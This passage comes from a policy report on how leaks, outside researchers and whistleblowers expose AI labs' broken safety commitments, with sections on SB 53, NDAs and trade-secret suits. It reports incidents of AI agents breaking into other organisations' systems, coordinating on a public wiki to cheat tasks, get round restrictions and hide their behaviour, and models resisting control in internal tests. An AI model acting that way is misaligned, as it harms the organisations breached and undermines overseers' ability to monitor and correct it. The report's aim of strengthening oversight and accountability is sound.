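Mills had too many sources for the account to rest on one employee with a grudge. But it does not identify a particular model, test or promised threshold, so a rival who wanted to check it would not know which records to ask for. The sources also may not have been describing a breach. Both companies had promised in the White House accord to monitor their models' alignment during training, and one purpose of that monitoring is to discover in internal tests whether a model deceives its monitors. A company would break that promise if its executives then ignored the results.

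The six reports compare as follows.

| Report | Promise or norm | Alleged departure | Who revealed it first | Lag | Lab's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | 20% of computing secured by July 2023, over four years | Repeated refusals of the team's requests | Leike in public, then unnamed sources | Up to 10 months after the pledge | Altman agreed with Leike that there was more to do |
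| GPT-4o, July 2024 | Test models before release | About a week for catastrophic-risk tests | Employees | Two months after release | No corners cut, but a stressful launch |
| Shorter testing, April 2025 | Months of testing, by custom | Days of testing | People familiar with the tests | Start of the practice unknown | Testing had become more efficient |
| Astra, September 2026 | Keep written reasoning monitorable | Recurrent depth | A person with knowledge of the model's development | Two days before release, probably months after the decision | "Confused reporting", then confirmation of lower monitorability |
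| Draft bill, October 2026 | State authority unless there is a strong federal law | Overriding state laws, with a high bar for federal action | Three people with knowledge, and the text | Unknown | Confirmed, with a promise to revise |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Internal controls that work | Models that resist control in tests | More than two dozen sources | Unknown | Both companies pointed to new precautions |

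The gaps in the lag column make it hard to measure how quickly leaks expose conduct. A story's date is public, but usually only people inside the lab know when the conduct began. Even the ten months for the Superalignment team is an upper limit, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it first turned down a request that it should have granted.

### Who disclosed the agents' break-ins?

In 2026, AI agents from several labs entered or tampered with other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are a different test of leaks because they happened partly in the open. An insider could have told a reporter, but a victim or a curious outsider could also have noticed and spoken up, so we can check whether insiders spoke first.

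Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, stresses that OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had. That is true, but OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach for most of the time in question, so its employees could not have leaked it then.

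The DseWiki case is more damaging to OpenAI. DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. According to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, agents began using it as a message board in May. They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. A moderator started deleting their pages in June, and the agents made backups.

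In late August a group of outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, found the pages while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the activity came from a type of cloud server that OpenAI sometimes uses.

Reuters published the findings on 4 September, three to four months after the activity began. Two people familiar with the matter told the news agency that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers could not have known that for certain, but repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode had given them a clue.

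Four people also told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at what its agents were doing, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It said it had disclosed relevant incidents and could not respond to the researchers' report before reading it.

In this case, the outsiders could show what the agents had written and when, but they needed insiders to tell them when OpenAI found out. Without that date, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had concealed the accident. The insiders' account became public only once the outsiders had something to publish.

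On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

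| Incident | Began | Who disclosed it first | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | The victim | 5 days |
| German-language wiki | May | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | The lab | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| US government websites | Summer | The lab | Weeks or months |

Koch lists an Australian Medicare site among the agents' targets, and The New York Times covered that incident on 23 September, but it is not clear who found it first. It is also unclear who first found the incidents involving Google's Gemini and three companies.

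A leak from inside the lab did not come first in any of the four clear cases. Koch quotes Altman as saying of OpenAI's disclosures that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

### The breaches nobody leaked

All six reports in the first table exist because somebody talked, so they cannot show what share of breaches is exposed. Suppose reporters learned of four broken safety commitments in a year. Readers would see the same four stories whether labs had broken ten commitments or forty, but the chance of exposure would be 40% in the first case and 10% in the second. A lab deciding whether it could get away with a breach would want to know that chance.

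In principle, one could estimate the total number of breaches the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and find marks on 20, they infer that they had marked about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds about 500. For breaches, those that insiders leaked would be the first catch and those that outsiders found would be the second.

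The method assumes that a fish caught the first time is as likely as any other to be caught the second time. Breaches don't meet this assumption, because an agent that fills a website with messages leaves traces that any outsider can find, while a shortened test leaves none outside the lab. The method also can't produce an estimate here, because it divides by the number of cases that appear in both tables above, which is zero.

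A lab's staff can evidently know about an embarrassing incident for some time without the public reading about it. People inside OpenAI knew about the wiki incident for weeks, and the public heard nothing until outsiders had found it independently. An employee may have approached a reporter who did not yet have enough to print.

Five of the six leaks concern OpenAI, two concern Anthropic (the November report covers both) and none concerns Meta or xAI. OpenAI may have behaved worse than the others, but it may also have more employees willing to talk or more reporters covering it. A rival could therefore be badly wrong to treat the lack of stories about xAI as evidence of good conduct.

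The leaks also tend to cover what many employees know. Dozens may hear that testers had only a week, and hundreds may have an opinion about whether a new model is safe, but very few see the training settings. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which cites Anthropic's own risk report, Anthropic once accidentally let training influence what its models wrote in their chains of thought. If the company hadn't disclosed this, one of the few people with access to the settings would have had to notice the mistake and leak it.

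## Where can a whistleblower go, and what does the law protect?

Suppose two labs have agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power until they settle on common safety tests. An infrastructure engineer at one of them, in San Francisco, sees that a training run has already used twice that amount. She has read the agreement, so she knows the run violates it. She wants to report the violation to someone who can act on it and to keep her job.

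Legal protection for a whistleblower depends more on whether her lab broke a law than on how serious the breach was, so she may not be protected if she reports only that the lab broke an agreement with another company.

### Telling someone inside the company

She would probably start with her manager. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, expects most concerns to be raised internally first. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, showing that three-quarters of the people it paid for useful tips had first tried to fix the problem inside their organisations. Her manager may be able to stop the run the same afternoon, which no regulator could do, but may also have approved it.

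If she doesn't trust him, she can look for a formal channel. Since 1 January 2026, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to accept anonymous reports. The company must give the whistleblower monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An officer accused in the report doesn't get the summary. The directors could therefore learn of the oversized run within about three months, but it may have finished by then.

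However, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters, SB 53 guarantees this channel only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the chips running may not qualify, and would then have to rely on her company's own policy.

In mid-2025 AIWI found that five of six leading AI companies had not published a whistleblowing policy. The exception was OpenAI, which released its policy in October 2024 after a public row over its confidentiality agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described that policy as general and short on specific guarantees. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting dispute. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Meta and Alphabet,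 Google's parent company, did not answer questions about theirs. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded to the group's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI also wants labs to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to that when Transformer published its article. Without such figures, an outsider who sees no complaints cannot tell whether staff have nothing to report or are afraid to speak up.

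Some evidence suggests that AI employees fear the consequences of reporting concerns. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes responses to an anonymous survey of AI company staff. One employee expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had not known of any government channel and thought that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The paper gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how common these views were. The survey also predates SB 53, which requires developers to notify staff of their rights, so some employees may be better informed now.

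### Which reports the law covers

If the company fires the engineer for speaking up, she can go to court or to a government agency. Four measures could affect her case, although Congress has not passed the last one.

| Measure, December 2026 | Who it covers | Which reports count | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5: in force | Employees in California | A suspected violation of any law or regulation, reported to a government agency or internally | Job back, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
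| SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, reported to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside with the power to act | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive: applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | A suspected breach of the AI Act, reported internally or to an authority, and sometimes publicly | Reversal of the retaliation, compensation under national law |
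| AI Whistleblower Protection Act: federal bill, pending | Current and former employees, contractors | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Job back, double back pay |

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke the law, so she can be protected even if she is wrong. But she does need to point to a law, which she can't do if the limit exists only in an agreement between two labs.

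AIWI pointed out the same gap in 2025. It warned that an employee who reported a lab for violating its own safety policy would have no protection unless the company had given its staff protections they could enforce in court.

SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how a developer manages them, or whether a large developer is following its framework. If a lab writes its limit into the framework, its voluntary pledge therefore becomes a legal duty. If the lab then exceeds the limit, section 1102.5 protects any Californian employee, including the engineer, who reports the violation to the government or to a superior.

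SB 53 also protects some warnings when nobody has broken a law. The warning must come from a covered employee and concern a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A safety evaluator could argue that an oversized, untested model poses such a risk, though that would be hard to argue before the model has finished training.

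Whether the law protects an employee who reports an oversized run can therefore depend on what else the lab has done. The table assumes that she reports to California's Attorney General.

| Circumstances | Infrastructure engineer | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The limit appears only in an agreement between the labs | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| The lab also wrote the limit into its published framework | Protected | Protected |
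| The lab also claimed publicly to be keeping to the limit | Protected if the claim concerned catastrophic risk | Protected if the claim concerned catastrophic risk |
| The run poses a catastrophic danger but breaks no law | Probably unprotected | Protected |

In the first case, she could still try a judge-made doctrine that stops employers from firing people for reasons that offend public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that recognise it, but say courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute. She would do better in New York or Illinois, where state law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if the conduct is legal.

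The computing records that prove a whistleblower's case may be trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets her disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If her lab has broken a promise but no law, it could fire her for the report and sue her over the records. The lab may also have a claim against her under her confidentiality agreement.

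### What Washington offers

No federal statute specifically protects AI employees, so some have presented safety concerns as financial ones. OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in July 2024 about contract terms that they said discouraged reports to the authorities. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint also alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. They point out that a company with no public commitments cannot mislead anyone about them, however dangerous its models are. Breaking a secret agreement between two labs would not mislead investors either, because they never heard of it.

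More lab employees can use securities law now than in 2024. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* mentions in passing. If Anthropic's executives falsely told shareholders that the company was keeping to a limit, an employee could report that as fraud.

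The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law of its kind. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

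*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill was also unfinished on 1 December, when lawmakers were arguing over what else to attach to it. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again under new Democratic majorities.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Grassley's bill is the strongest proposal because it covers dangers that are still legal. The bill's test, a "substantial and specific" danger, has applied to federal employees for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The paper gives the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as one did, reaching Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have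 protected that employee for warning the government.

The bill would help the engineer less, because she would have to show that her lab was ignoring a specific danger, and a large training run is dangerous only if the resulting model is. It would help an employee much more if her lab had broken a promise to guard its models against theft, because it covers security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. Wilson and colleagues wanted a broader rule, under which no company could stop employees from telling the government about broken public commitments. That rule would cover breaches of a published limit but not a private one.

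The bill also pays no rewards. It would give employees up to six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500, but a long deadline does not make the process faster. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing under the aviation industry's whistleblower law. The government took nearly four years to investigate his complaint of retaliation. Another three years passed before his deposition, and he died before completing it. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting a whistleblower move to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days.

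### If she worked in Europe

An engineer in Paris or Dublin would have stronger protection if she found a breach of European law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If her employer punishes her after she makes a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. She can go to an authority without first reporting internally. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a secure online tool for reports about AI companies. The engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would give her little protection against dismissal in California.

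Unlike the American measures in the table, the directive also protects some people who go public. An employee may speak to a reporter if the authority has failed to act within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger.

Even so, the AI Act does not require labs to keep their promises to competitors. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she could report the oversized run if her lab had skipped that work. If the lab had done that work and merely exceeded the limit, she would have nothing to report under the Act.

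A 1998 British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. An evaluator at DeepMind in London who thought a model was dangerous, but not catastrophically so, might therefore have a better claim than one in California.

### Lawyers, support groups and reporters

The engineer would be wise to see a lawyer before choosing a route. If she suspects a violation, the 2016 law lets her show the lawyer trade secrets. Support groups can help her find one. Another nonprofit, Psst, lets people deposit information in an encrypted store, where its lawyers look for others with similar concerns. This could help when one employee knows what the lab promised and another knows what it did. Wilson and colleagues, one of whom works with Psst, note that several Boeing whistleblowers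 saw safety hazards without knowing about one another, which made each one easier to dismiss.

Contact with outsiders can get an employee fired, as three OpenAI safety researchers found in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to a safety researcher outside the company. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. It said this was for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

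The three told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also said they had never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

SB 53 would not have protected the conversations, because it does not cover reports to outside researchers. It might protect the warnings the three had given inside OpenAI, if those concerned a catastrophic danger. They would have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That rule favours employees, but a company can often point to another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI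 said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies.

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Their letter gave employees no new rights, but when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, their committees will be able to summon witnesses and demand records. Section 1102.5 protects people who testify to a public body holding an inquiry, but again only if they reasonably believe that they are revealing a violation of law.

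Reporters offer anonymity and can publish within days, but in California neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects employees who talk to them. Wilson and colleagues quote an employee who thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but who would have preferred a more direct channel.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in what moves people to report and what happens to them afterwards. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a support group. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range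 where the evidence was unclear.

| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motives, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

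At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick compared with how long the wrongdoing lasted, which was typically about three years in the 19 cases of continuing misconduct with a known end. Many had hesitated because they feared retaliation, felt social pressure or doubted that anyone would act.

Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would take anonymous tips, protect people from retaliation and pay them a share of any fine. The 30 cases they studied best support the protection from retaliation. The cases provide little evidence about rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker rely on experiments and economic theory instead. The evidence on anonymity is just as thin. Four people sought it and got it at first,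 but two were later exposed.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips bring in. At those rates, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk to stay free to criticise the company. A reward scheme for AI would therefore need much larger fines, or a bigger share of them, to make up for what a senior researcher could lose. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for the same reason.

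Like the leaks that reached the press, these cases cannot show how likely a witness is to speak up, because someone spoke up in every one. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording information about colleagues who had chosen not to report, but they found too little to publish.

Fame also skews the sample. A list of notable whistleblowers is more likely to include someone who lost a job and sued than someone who reported anonymously and got the problem fixed. Retaliation may therefore be less common, and anonymity more common, among whistleblowers in general than among these 30. But the engineer has probably heard of the famous cases, and she may judge her own chances by them.

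### What the rival lab would learn

None of these routes takes a report directly to the rival lab. An internal report can end the breach without the rival hearing of it, and a regulator's investigation may stay confidential for months. The rival would learn sooner from a congressional hearing or a newspaper story, but the whistleblower would have less legal protection for talking to a reporter.

Telling the rival directly would be the fastest route and probably the most dangerous for her. Every American measure in the table protects reports to the authorities or to her own employer, and trade-secret law exists largely to keep a company's confidential information from its competitors. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a whistleblower law without such limits would let companies obtain one another's secrets by hiring the people who know them.

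From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the whistleblower reports it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so even if they include the engineer's report, her lab's rival will not be able to tell which company it concerned.

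## What do confidentiality agreements stop people from saying?

The evaluator who knows that her lab tested a model for three weeks instead of three months probably signed a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) when she joined. This contract forbids her to share her employer's confidential information, which labs can define broadly enough to include a testing schedule. She probably didn't think hard about signing it, since very few people seriously consider turning down a job because of the hiring paperwork, as the Institute for Law & AI observes.

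Under an NDA, a former employee can still give her opinion that the lab was careless about safety, provided she reveals no inside details. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids her to criticise the company, even with facts that anyone can look up. Companies often ask for one when somebody leaves, in return for severance pay.

Equity conditions make such promises expensive to break. AI researchers receive much of their pay as shares, or rights to shares, which *vest* (become theirs to keep) over several years. A condition may let the company cancel a researcher's shares, or stop her from selling them, if she breaks the agreement or refuses to sign it.

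Trade-secret law binds a former employee even if she has signed nothing. Her old lab can sue her for disclosing a trade secret, and prosecutors can sometimes charge her with a crime. But the law covers less than a typical NDA, which can also cover confidential information that has no commercial value.

| Restraint | Current employee | Someone who has left | Their new employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | May not share confidential information outside the company | Usually the same, often with no end date | Has signed nothing, but risks a lawsuit if it encourages a breach |
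| Non-disparagement clause | May not criticise the company, if the contract has such a clause | May not criticise the company, sometimes for life | No restriction |
| Equity condition | May lose shares for breaking the rules | May lose vested shares, or the chance to sell them | No restriction |
| Trade-secret law | May not disclose secrets or take them for another use | The same, but may use general skills and experience | May not obtain secrets improperly, or use them if it has reason to know that someone else did |

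The three-week test is probably confidential, but it may not be a trade secret. Her old lab could argue that competitors could use its testing schedule to predict when its next model will come out. That argument would be weaker for a model the lab released last year. Revealing that the lab broke its word on that model would embarrass it, but wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

### OpenAI's exit papers

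In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign an NDA and promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to admit that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in shares, most of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign when he left that spring. After Piper's story, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, though it would have had little reason to if nearly everyone signed. Within days the company promised to drop the terms and told most former employees that their non-disparagement clauses no longer applied, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

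Until then, a rival might have been reassured that so few former OpenAI employees criticised the company's safety work. Some of them may have had no complaints, but others had signed agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of the signers had left OpenAI and four still worked there, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees withheld their names.

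The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar former employees from criticising them, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. It also asked companies to support open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after the official channels had failed.

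Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but changed very little. Had Kokotajlo signed the exit papers, he could have lost his shares for saying this. But his complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, so a rival could not have used it to check a particular promise. The details a rival would need, such as test dates and computing logs, usually fall under the ordinary NDA that people sign on joining. When OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause, it therefore mostly freed former employees to share their opinions rather than these details.

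The employees who complained to the SEC that July relied on an SEC rule against NDAs that stop people from reporting securities violations to the agency. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the employees' lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule because they made no exception for such reports.

Anthropic changed its terms that summer too. It acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, but said it had never tied them to vested shares. It promised to remove the clauses and not to enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause in 2025 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had written a critical memoir. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, but she testified about the company to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Outsiders know less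 about the exit terms at Google and xAI.

These changes are voluntary, and Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) warned in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that nobody could enforce such commitments unless the law required them. A promise not to retaliate against people who go public would also be hard to apply. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 gave different accounts of the dismissals, so such a promise would have helped the researchers only if someone had ruled on which account was true.

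### When a law overrides the contract

American courts usually let adults give up rights by contract. A judge may refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the evaluator can't know in advance whether a judge would do so in her case.

Some statutes clearly limit what a confidentiality agreement can forbid. No agreement can waive the protections of the federal law for people who report fraud against shareholders. California's general whistleblower law is less clear, because it bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting violations but does not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that such wording covered an individual employee's NDA. SB 53 does mention contracts, though it protects fewer employees. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would stop a worker from making a disclosure that the whistleblowing law protects.

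In California, these exceptions are unlikely to help the evaluator if her lab has only broken a promise to a competitor, so her NDA probably still binds her.

A broad NDA can also silence people whom the law would protect. Suppose an employee's NDA forbids her to give "any third party" any "non-public information" about the lab's models. If the lab has violated SB 53 by misreporting its tests, she can tell California's Attorney General despite the contract. But she may not know that, and the contract she signed appears to forbid it. One respondent to the anonymous survey described earlier read a confidentiality agreement this way. Even if a good lawyer tells the employee she would win, she may not want to spend a year in a legal dispute.

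The lab may not have meant to silence her. The Institute suggests that some companies write very broad NDAs as a precaution. A short sentence in the contract listing whom she may tell would remove some of the doubt, with almost no downside for the lab.

### xAI and Apple against OpenAI

American companies filed a record 1,552 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies are using these suits against competitors and former employees partly because other intellectual-property laws protect their work poorly. California voids nearly all non-competes, so a trade-secret suit is one of the few legal options an employer has left there.

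In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and was leaving for OpenAI. It alleged that he copied secrets from his work laptop on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets. OpenAI later said that he had never worked there.

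xAI sued OpenAI itself that September, claiming that it had encouraged several people to steal source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI had shown that eight of its staff moved to OpenAI within a short period, she found, but not that OpenAI had done anything wrong, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. xAI asked for six months to look for evidence. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), and Lin refused.

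The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he described how it trained Grok 4, perhaps from a slide marked "confidential". Lin found no good reason to infer that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a trade secret. They might have thought the material was merely sensitive, or that "confidential" referred to the recruitment process. Even if Li disclosed a secret, OpenAI only received it passively, and a company is liable for acquiring a secret only if it actively seeks it. Lin wrote that asking candidates about their past work was a routine part of hiring, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*.

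On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good, saying that it would be "futile" for xAI to continue (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). Lin refused that request on 30 September, so OpenAI had to pay its own lawyers. She ruled that xAI's claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, 2026).

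Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it alleges the active conduct that xAI could not show. Apple claims that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews. It also claims that another former employee used a security flaw to download files from Apple's network after leaving. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that on 30 November Apple raised its count of allegedly stolen secrets to at least 481.

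OpenAI denies the claims. In October it agreed not to use the disputed information, after a judge indicated he would probably issue an order. It countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets and of using "expansive employment restraints" to keep engineers (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI also claims that 400 people have left Apple to join it, and that Apple's practices would let Apple accuse almost any of them (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple replied that the case was about deliberate theft, not information people had kept by accident.

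### What a hiring lab would rather not know

Suppose the evaluator remarks at her new job that nobody really tests for three months. On Lin's reasoning, the executive who hears about it has done nothing wrong, because he never asked for the information. The remark is riskier for her, since Mondaq warns that a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets could be sued, though the company hiring him would not necessarily face a lawsuit.

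The executive's risk rises if he tries to find out whether she is right. Asking her which tests her old lab skipped, and questioning others who used to work there, would start to look like seeking a competitor's confidential information. If he then shortened his own lab's tests because of what she had told him, the competitor could accuse him of using that information. The competitor would still have to prove that the schedule was a trade secret, and might fail, but his lawyers would probably prefer to avoid a lawsuit.

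The lab can also lose its new employee because of a lawsuit. When Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber, the court barred a former Waymo engineer from overseeing Uber's work on laser sensors, and Uber later fired him. A lab that hired the evaluator to design tests would not want her to talk about her last job if a judge might then bar her from testing.

Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, which offers legal advice to companies, recommends training hiring managers to tell candidates explicitly not to disclose proprietary material from former employers. The manager is thinking of source code and prototypes, but a candidate may well assume the instruction also covers skipped safety tests. She has little reason to ask, since staying quiet is safer for her.

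Labs may be more cautious than the law requires. Lin ruled that interviewers may ask about past work, and a California court decided in 2020, in Apple's favour, that former employees may use their own knowledge in a new job. Proving that a competitor has used a stolen AI secret is also difficult. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* says the xAI case would have faced this problem if it had gone further. But a lab gains little from learning that a competitor has broken a promise unless it plans to act on the information, so even a small risk of being sued may deter it from asking. Nobody outside the labs knows how often this happens, because there is no record of the conversations that lawyers prevent.

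### Why the labs want secrecy

Labs have good reasons to enforce confidentiality, including the risk of theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit companies in China. The Institute for Law & AI also says that developers would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could quickly obtain the results.

Some information is also dangerous to disclose. An evaluator who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may have a record of the questions that produced that help. If she published the record to prove that her lab had ignored the danger, she would also show others how to get the same help.

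Employees may also speak more frankly when they expect their words to stay inside the company. A researcher who fears that her message will end up in a newspaper may write that a model "raises questions" when she thinks it is unsafe, or she may raise the concern only in conversation. Her managers would then make worse decisions, and an auditor who later read the records would learn less from them.

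These arguments justify protecting training methods, dangerous test results and unfinished discussions, but they give a lab much less reason to hide that it broke a commitment.

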